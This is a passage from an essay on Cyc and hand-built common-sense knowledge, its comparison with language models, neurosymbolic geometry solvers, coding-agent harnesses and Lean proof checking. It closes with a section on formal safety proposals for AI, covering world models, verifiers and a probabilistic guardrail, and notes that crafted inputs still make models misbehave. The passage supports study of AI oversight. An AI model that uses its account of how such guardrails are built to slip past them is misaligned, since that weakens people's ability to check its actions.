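(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

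which means that a person *x* loves *y* whenever *y* is a child of *x*.

To prove that *p* is smiling, the inference engine assumes that *p* is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Rules 6 and 1 imply that people love their daughters, so *p* loves *d*. By rule 5, *p* knows that *d* has walked, and because she had never walked before, this is a significant accomplishment under rule 4. By rule 2, *p* is then happy, and by rule 3, *p* smiles, which contradicts the assumption. Cyc keeps the whole chain, so it can print the steps when a user wants to know why.

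The result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because the rules are true only by default. Some parents, for instance, don't love their children. If each of the six rules held independently 95 percent of the time, all six would hold only about 74 percent of the time. MYCIN handled such doubts with certainty factors, and Cyc originally did too. Lenat dropped them because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and tiny differences decided which rule won. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against an answer and gives some precedence over others. For example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but Lenat and Marcus suppose that most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he speaks mainly Basque, because the argument about Vitoria is more specific.

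Cyc also files each assertion under one or more contexts, since an assertion can be true in one context and false in another. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but you can see a heart during heart surgery, and you can't see either in total darkness. Similarly, Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. Without this separation, a large knowledge base would be full of contradictions.

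Cyc's builders, whom Lenat called ontologists, tried to make each rule as general as they could. From a sentence about a wet horse in a barn, they might extract "horses have heads" and widen it to "animals have heads". Writing a separate rule for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as "moose aren't mice", would take on the order of a hundred million rules. Cyc covers these pairs with a single rule that two groups in the biological classification don't overlap unless one is part of the other. Its thirty million assertions therefore represent a far larger number of facts.

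### The theorem prover that always timed out

Lenat wanted a language in which people could state almost anything they say to each other, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. Reasoning in a language that expressive is extremely slow, and no program can derive everything that follows from statements in it. SNOMED CT's designers avoided this problem by restricting what editors could state. Cyc's designers kept the expressive language and stored extra copies of the knowledge in simpler forms, each with a fast program for one kind of problem.

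Cyc had 20 of these special-purpose reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains of location. It can establish that Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up the answer in a precomputed table instead of going through Texas, the United States and the Earth. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical ones. On a hard question, Cyc runs the reasoners in turn, choosing at each step the most efficient one that can make progress. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team would show Cyc's reasoning to a human expert, find out what shortcut the expert used and often write another reasoner.

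The last resort was a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any statement in the knowledge base. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat admitted that over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. About ten years before the paper, the team had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

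This is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, observed inside the largest common-sense knowledge base anyone had built by hand. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc still often produced arguments a hundred steps long within seconds. But people had to write the methods for using the facts as well as the facts themselves. If no special-purpose reasoner could reach a conclusion, Cyc couldn't either, even when the conclusion followed from its knowledge base. Former employees whom Liu quotes go further, saying that much of what customers saw came from algorithms that programmers had written for the project at hand, sometimes the night before a demonstration. Those claims come from anonymous forum posts, though they fit Lenat's own account of how new reasoners came about.

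### Cost and customers

Liu puts the total cost at about $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. Hiring more staff might not have helped much. Lenat and Marcus mention that Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, tried larger teams. Total output generally fell, they say, because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. That is probably the most direct evidence in Cyc's record that hand-building scales badly.

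WIRED reported that Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, that the Cleveland Clinic had experimented with it for medical research, and that the US National Security Agency had apparently used it to look for terrorist threats in international communications. Another government project stored over 200,000 assertions about terrorist groups and attacks. At the clinic, Cyc translated researchers' questions about heart surgery into database queries, and the researchers picked the intended meaning from a list. Lenat said that the clinic's project required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc. If that figure is right, Cyc's general knowledge was useful for this specialized task, but nobody outside has checked it.

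Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) advertised Cyc as "Actually Intelligent". At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Lenat had more modestly called Cycorp "the last surviving large expert system company".

### Project Halo

Outsiders could rarely compare Cyc with other systems. The best opportunity was a 2002–03 pilot paid for by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. He wanted to build what Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* calls a "digital Aristotle", a tutor with access to the world's knowledge. Teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their systems then had to answer 100 new questions in the style of the US Advanced Placement exam, which secondary-school students take for university credit. The teams translated the questions into logic themselves, and a committee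 checked that they hadn't added hints. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations.

| Team | General knowledge at the start | Multiple-choice questions correct | Running time | Running time after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | A library of general concepts | About 70% | About 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Ontoprise | None | About 70% | About 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc | Just over 50% | Over 12 hours | About 27 hours |

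The gap was smaller over the whole exam. Most markers gave all three systems more than 40 percent for correctness, about an average grade for a student. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, and Ontoprise slightly higher than Cycorp. Cycorp lost some multiple-choice marks because its program could return several letters when it failed to find a single answer, but it did slightly better than the others on the detailed calculations. Its explanations were usually correct, but they included so many trivial steps that the chemistry was hard to find, and some ran to more than 16 pages.

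Chemistry is a poor test of common sense, so this result is weak evidence of how Cyc would handle everyday questions. But under Lenat's theory, a broad base should make a new subject easier to add, and Ontoprise did at least as well as Cycorp starting from nothing. The organisers had included some questions that called for a little common sense, and were surprised that Cycorp didn't do better on them. Encoding the textbook cost about $10,000 a page.

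### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the project was impossible in principle. He had argued since the 1960s that everyday competence is mostly know-how rather than a set of facts. Someone who understands chairs can sit down without thinking, see that a tired guest needs one and judge whether it will hold a person changing a light bulb. One could list facts about chairs for years and still leave out these abilities.

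Dreyfus also argued that rules can't determine when they apply. The parent in Cyc's example won't smile if the child's first step is towards an open staircase. An ontologist can add that exception, but it may need exceptions too, because there may be a gate at the top of the stairs or the parent may not have noticed them. Each correction is another rule, and something has to determine when to use it. He thought this regress ends only when people rely on a skill that is not a rule.

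Hubert Dreyfus discussed Cyc at length in the new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 reissue of his 1972 book. He argued that adding more facts would make Cyc's problem worse, because it would have to search through more of them to find the relevant ones. People, by contrast, usually see what matters faster as they gain experience.

Lenat's practical answer was to make rules true by default, sort them into contexts and add exceptions as they came up. That doesn't stop the regress, but an engineer needs only enough rules for the common cases. Lenat also denied that a machine needs a body, pointing to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and couldn't use her hands, yet had learned a great deal from books read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, with feelings, and that others moved her around in the world.

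LLMs are a more extreme case than Madeleine, since a model trained only on text has no body. Yet they can answer a huge range of everyday questions, including the one about the smiling parent. This counts against Dreyfus's view that such understanding depends on having a body, although people with bodies wrote the text. The models' success supports his argument about rules, because nobody gave them a list of common-sense facts with exceptions, and he had allowed in 1992 that neural networks escape that argument. Lenat and Marcus concede, however, that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and the 1985 plan for Cyc had left out visual knowledge.

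### Was Cyc a failure?

Liu thinks symbolic AI's history did prove that hand-built knowledge cannot scale to general intelligence. He concludes that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. Its known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, of the kind that IBM or Oracle also sold. Cyc never competed on the public benchmarks that other AI researchers used. Liu also points out that Lenat held that a machine needs common sense before it can understand language, so after forty years of adding common sense, Cyc should have been good at language. But in 2023 Lenat and Marcus were hoping that LLMs would help Cyc with its English.

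Lenat has had sympathetic commentators too. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus calls him the first person "to try really hard" to make symbolic AI work, and quotes a defence of Cyc as the most expressive knowledge base in existence. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) considers Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

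Defenders of Cyc usually say that it was closed, poorly funded by today's standards and never openly tested. Its $200 million cost averages $5 million a year over forty years, while Liu notes that companies have spent around $100 million on training a single LLM. But the trouble with larger teams suggests that a bigger budget would have been hard to spend well. The lack of open tests is a better point, and critics of Cyc have made it too. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so outsiders couldn't tell how much common sense it contained. Without such an evaluation, it is hard to prove that Cyc failed at everything, but Cycorp had decades to publish one.

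From the early 2000s, Cycorp gave away a small part of Cyc, called OpenCyc, and let researchers use a larger version. Liu found no substantial applications of either. OpenCyc left out most of what made Cyc distinctive, so its apparent lack of applications is weak evidence about the full system.

Cyc is strong evidence against Lenat's forecast that a few million hand-written rules would let a machine learn the rest by reading. It is weaker evidence that people could never write down enough, since one company tried one design and kept most of the results to itself.

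### Joining Cyc to an LLM

By 2023 Lenat no longer presented Cyc as sufficient by itself. In a paper that year, he and Marcus list 16 abilities that a general AI would need before people could trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. About half are kinds of reasoning, such as deduction, analogy, finding the best explanation, handling "every" and "some" correctly, and withdrawing a conclusion when new facts arrive. Others concern explanation and judgement, such as justifying an answer, modelling what other people know, recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and following ethical principles that users can inspect. The rest are practical, such as speed, language and breadth of knowledge. Lenat and Marcus write that LLMs beat Cyc on speed and breadth but struggled with most of the other abilities.

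The paper proposes five ways to combine the two:

- Cyc could check an LLM's statements and reject false ones.
- It could generate millions or billions of true statements that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, as training material for LLMs.
- LLMs could translate English into Cyc's language, giving Cyc new candidate rules, which Cyc would correct and test against what it already contains.
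- Cyc could work out the consequences of what a user has said and pass them to the LLM.
- It could supply a chain of reasons, with sources, for an answer that the LLM suggests.

The last proposal has a loose precedent. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical analysis produced many doubtful links between genetic mutations and diseases, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. This was much faster than having Cyc search for causes without a suggested link. The other proposals depend heavily on translation, but in the paper's one example, GPT-3 mistranslated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, writing that the date had touched the object. Later LLMs are far better at formal languages, so this obstacle is probably smaller now. The paper reports no test of a combined system.

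Some of its complaints about LLMs are out of date. When Lenat and Marcus questioned ChatGPT, it answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Current models seldom make errors that simple. The claim that LLMs remember rather than infer is the most outdated, since models now do mathematics well beyond the Olympiad level they had reached by 2025. Models still invent facts and references, though less often, and carefully designed inputs can still make them misbehave. The complaint about explanations also holds. An LLM can give reasons for its answer and link to sources, but those reasons need not be what produced the answer, whereas the chain of reasoning Cyc prints is how it actually derived its answer.

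### After Lenat

Cycorp has stayed in business since Lenat's death in August 2023. Liu wrote to ask who runs the company, how large Cyc is now and whether Cycorp has tested it on public benchmarks, but got no reply.

In 2025, after a workshop of more than 50 researchers, Vinay Chaudhri, who had worked on SRI's entry in Project Halo, and colleagues proposed an open successor to Cyc. Many groups would contribute modules of knowledge to a shared framework, following agreed conventions and testing the modules on practical applications. Outsiders could then measure what the knowledge adds, which they could rarely do with Cyc. Contributors could use LLMs to draft entries, so the cost per page should be far below Project Halo's. People would still have to check the drafts and keep thousands of modules consistent, and Cycorp found that work hard to divide even within one company.

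## How hand-built, learned and combined systems compare in performance and trustworthiness

### Common sense from McCarthy to language models

John McCarthy proposed writing common sense down in logic 25 years before Cyc began. His *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described an "advice taker", a program that people would improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting it. McCarthy defined the program as having common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of those facts. In his example, someone at a desk at home has to get to the airport. From premises such as "the car is at home" and "one can drive anywhere in the county", the program derives that the traveller should walk to the car and drive. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this conclusion didn't follow from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might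 cancel the flight.

Maarten Sap and colleagues avoided this difficulty in ATOMIC, a database they released in 2019, by abandoning deduction. Crowd workers wrote short English phrases that link an event to something likely. For example, "X attacks Y" has the link "hindered by" to "X is restrained". A neural network called COMET was then trained on these handwritten entries to write new ones for events that nobody had covered.

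The next step was to have a language model write the database. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few human-written entries at a time as examples and had it continue the list. Knowledge distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one, and here the output was readable text. GPT-3 wrote 165,000 events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written database, and about 6.5 million entries. People judged 10,000 of the entries, and a second network learned from those judgements to filter out bad ones. The team then trained versions of COMET on the different databases, and human raters marked samples of the entries and of each version's answers.

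| Database | Entries | Entries accepted | COMET's answers accepted after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, looser filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 scored 73.3 percent on the test in the last column, so the small model beat the large one that generated its training data. The human-written entries cost about six cents each, and GPT-3's cost about a tenth of a cent. Cyc's rules cost around $7 each, but they are much more general and have to work inside an inference engine.

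This is some of the best direct evidence that people are poorly suited to writing common-sense knowledge on a large scale, but it is narrow. The comparison covered seven relations, all about the causes and effects of what people do, and left out physical knowledge and time. The human-written entries came from crowd workers, not Cyc's ontologists. People were also still needed, because without their 10,000 judgments the machine-written database was worse than the human-written one.

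Standard tests of common sense have since become too easy to separate the leading language models. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system must work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The challenge's designers expected this to require common-sense reasoning, but by 2019 neural networks were getting about 90 percent right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), co-written by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, accepted the result but denied that it showed general common sense. On HellaSwag, where a system chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, about the same as people. Neither this score nor the Winograd result came from a hand-written knowledge base.

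### Geometry with and without a neural network

Olympiad geometry allows a cleaner comparison, because a proof is either right or wrong and researchers have swapped the parts of a combined system one at a time. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced that system, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which joins a neural network to a symbolic engine. The engine applies hand-written rules of geometry, along with algebra for angles, ratios and distances, until it proves the theorem or can derive nothing new. If it gets stuck, the network proposes an extra point or line and the engine tries again.

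Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. When the engine can't find a proof, the network adds the midpoint *D* of *BC*. Since *BD* = *DC*, triangles *ABD* and *ACD* have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles are equal. Adding the midpoint is the hard step, because one could add infinitely many other points. This is the combinatorial explosion again, and the network is meant to avoid most of it by selecting points that are likely to help.

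The network learned without human proofs. The engine produced 100 million theorems with proofs from nearly a billion random diagrams, and about nine million of the proofs used an added construction. As with Stockfish, the hand-built part generated the training data for the learned part.

Later papers tried other combinations on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) retested an algebraic technique from the 1970s that turns a diagram into polynomial equations. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAGeo, which replaced the neural network with hand-written heuristics. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh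 and colleagues, 2025) improved both the neural network and the symbolic engine of the original AlphaGeometry.

| System | Source of added points | Solved, out of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | None | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with GPT-4 | General language model | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with older heuristics | Hand-written templates | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
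| Engine with Wu's method | None | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Trained network | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Faster engine with random points | Chance | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Trained network | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| HAGeo | Newer hand-written heuristics | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several trained networks | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

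The average human gold medallist would solve about 26. Later results weakened the original paper's case that the network was indispensable. In that paper, the network added 11 problems to the engine's 14, while the hand-written templates added only four. Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with ten problems, but Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, 14 of them within five seconds each on a laptop. Adding points at random, with an engine about 20 times faster, then matched AlphaGeometry's score, so much of the network's apparent contribution could be achieved by guessing more often.

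HAGeo's heuristics are also very different from the templates they replaced. A typical template adds the midpoint of *AD* when *M* is the midpoint of *AB* and *N* is the midpoint of *CD*. HAGeo calculates coordinates for the whole diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It picks several such points, runs the engine and repeats this up to 4,096 times. On a new set of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 263 with up to 2,048 attempts, while random points solved 204 and AlphaGeometry solved 177. AlphaGeometry had to run with a much smaller search than in its original test, but that probably made little difference, since Trinh and colleagues had found that it could solve 21 of that test's 30 problems with an even smaller search.

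HAGeo used hand-built knowledge to beat a trained network. The result is hard to use against Sutton, however, because that knowledge fits on a page and the system relies mostly on search, which he also recommends. AlphaGeometry2 also overtook HAGeo by using better networks. It solved 42 of the 50 problems in a set covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, while its engine alone solved 16. The full system missed eight problems, including six that its formal language could not express, so somebody would have had to extend the language before it could attempt them.

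Language models then caught up without an engine. GPT-4 had solved none of the 30 problems when it wrote whole proofs in English, and OpenAI's o1 model also scored zero in Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison of February 2025. Five months later, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 on the full IMO, enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) contrasts this with DeepMind's 2024 entry, which combined AlphaGeometry2 with a system that wrote proofs for Lean. That entry needed experts to translate the problems, ran for two to three days and scored 28. Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English within the 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI's model also scored 35, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that it used no tools or internet access.

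Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The 2025 results are better evidence about engines, because the two companies behind them said that their models worked in ordinary language.

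DeepMind still helped Gemini by training it further on theorem-proving data, giving it a selection of good solutions and adding general hints on approaching IMO problems. But nobody wrote geometry rules for it, and the same model also handled algebra and number theory, which AlphaGeometry could not attempt. The engines are still cheaper to run. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each on ordinary processors.

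### Marcus's argument and the coding agents

Marcus argues for neurosymbolic AI on the grounds that networks learn well but generalise poorly beyond their training data, while symbolic systems generalise well but can't learn. Someone who knows *y* = 3*x* + 2 can apply it to any number, including new ones. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus lists three things a mind needs: variables of this kind, structures that keep "horse rides astronaut" distinct from "astronaut rides horse", and records that separate individuals from kinds.

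Marcus's evidence includes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. With eight rings, it takes at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. Researchers at Apple found that language models failed at about this size when they had to write out the moves. Another group got much better results by letting models write a program instead. Marcus takes this as vindication, because the models rely on Python, which is symbolic, to do what they can't do reliably themselves.

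In 2026 Marcus extended the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." As evidence, he points to leaked source code with a 3,167-line component containing 486 branch points.

Marcus is right that these are combined systems, which counts against Hinton's 2018 claim that recent progress had come from data and "not from people putting programs inside". But calling a tool like Python is different from encoding knowledge, because Python contains no facts about towers, medicine or tax. In the Hanoi case, the model supplies the method by writing the program, and Python carries out the steps without errors. Lenat and the expert-system builders bet that people would supply the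 knowledge, and the use of a Python interpreter doesn't support that bet. The 486 branch points are also weak evidence, because ordinary software is full of if-then branches and counting them doesn't show how much they add to what the model can do.

A better test is to keep the model fixed and vary the software around it, often called a harness. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared two harnesses for agents that build machine-learning systems: MLEvolve, which organises the work with a hand-designed search tree, and Malena, a plain coding session. Weaker models did better with the search tree, but as the models got stronger, the plain session came to match or beat it. For strong models, adding planners, search trees or teams of workers helped little and often made results worse.

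*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests a similar pattern. Its hypothesis is that an agent's success rate rises steeply as programmers add the few basic parts it needs, such as a way to run commands and read and write files, and that further scaffolding mostly improves safety and convenience. This is based partly on a minimal agent that solved about 74 percent of the tasks on a well-known coding benchmark.

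This is Sutton's pattern over a shorter period, with hand-written strategies helping until the model improves enough to do better without them. Some of the strategies made results worse, which is stronger evidence than most that built-in knowledge can hinder a system. Symbolic tools are still useful, since even the plain coding session needs an interpreter, a file system and a loop that people programmed.

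### Symbol-like structure that nobody wrote

A network might also develop something like symbols by itself. A network stores information as vectors, or lists of numbers, and the simplest way to represent a sentence would be to add up the vectors for its words. But then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out identical. Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 that a network could instead combine each word with its role, such as subject or object, before adding. If *f* stands for the vectors of the items and *r* for those of their roles, the representation is

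*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. In a toy version, *A* is 1, *B* is 2 and *C* is 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair *CA* becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while *AC* becomes (1, 3).

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this scheme without being designed to. They fitted the equation to a network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the equation's output and checked whether the network's behavior changed. Behavior stayed largely the same in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven language models. They could also edit the structure. After a model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer",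 they moved "clever" to the role that describes the object, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

Smolensky co-wrote the paper, so he was testing his own theory, and its most extensive analysis covers a single model on arithmetic, logic, code and language, where one would most expect to find symbols. But an edit that changes behaviour in the predicted way is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The finding supports both Marcus's view that structure matters and his opponents' view that nobody has to write it in. It doesn't make the model easier to trust, though, because users can't inspect a structure that researchers need special equations to extract.

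### What a proof checker guarantees

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, recommend combined systems particularly where people need explanations and trustworthiness. The best working example is in mathematics, where proof checkers such as Lean verify proofs written in a formal language. A small core program, called the kernel, checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it.

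Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, both have about 2.4 billion billion terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial as the table grows.

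A reader can trust that the argument is valid without following all of it, but someone who understands the subject has to check that the Lean definitions of VP and VNP match the ones mathematicians use. If someone had accidentally defined VP as an empty class, Lean would accept a trivial proof that it differs from VNP. Checking a few definitions is far less work than checking a long proof.

Symbolic reasoning is not always this reliable. DeepMind said in *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024) that a computer had verified all of the system's olympiad solutions. Duan and colleagues later found that its proof for a 2020 problem assumed without justification that three points lay on a line. They suspect a programming mistake. Lean reduces this risk by checking every proof with a small kernel. Cyc, which Lenat and Marcus wanted to use as a check on language models, would be a much weaker safeguard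 because its rules are true only by default.

### Formal guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. It calls for a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions will meet the specification, or at least bounds the probability that they will. For an AI that runs a chemical plant, the verifier might prove that the pressure stays below a limit. That proof depends on the world model, so if the model omits valve corrosion, the plant could still explode even though the proof is valid.

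Much therefore depends on who writes the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of options, from a simulator that a neural network learns from data to explicit causal models that experts audit in full. AI could draft the explicit models, which would spare people most of the manual entry that Cyc required, but people would still have to audit them. Engineers already have most of the equations for a chemical plant. A general-purpose assistant, however, affects people, companies and governments, so its world model would have to cover much of what Cyc tried to cover.

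Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is always about a model, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complicated to model in the necessary detail. He also argues that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Supporters can answer that guarantees are worth having in narrower settings, such as software or an electricity grid. Britain's research agency ARIA took up the idea with a £59 million programme under Dalrymple. AI can now write long formal proofs, which has made the verifier the easiest of the three parts, but this does little for the world model or the specification, where Dickson's objection applies.

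Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, would have a machine learn the world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would consider many theories and weight each by how well the evidence supports it. Suppose a proposed action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm under a theory with 90 percent support, and a 20 percent chance under another with 10 percent support. The weighted average is about 2.1 percent, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1 percent would stop the action, even though the risk is below that limit under the likelier theory.

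This avoids writing the world model by hand, but it gives up the certainty of a proof. The probabilities come from a neural network that only approximates the ideal calculation and may fail to generate the theory that matters. A user could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build this kind of predictor. Neither proposal has yet produced a guarantee for a general-purpose AI, and both still require people to say what counts as harm.
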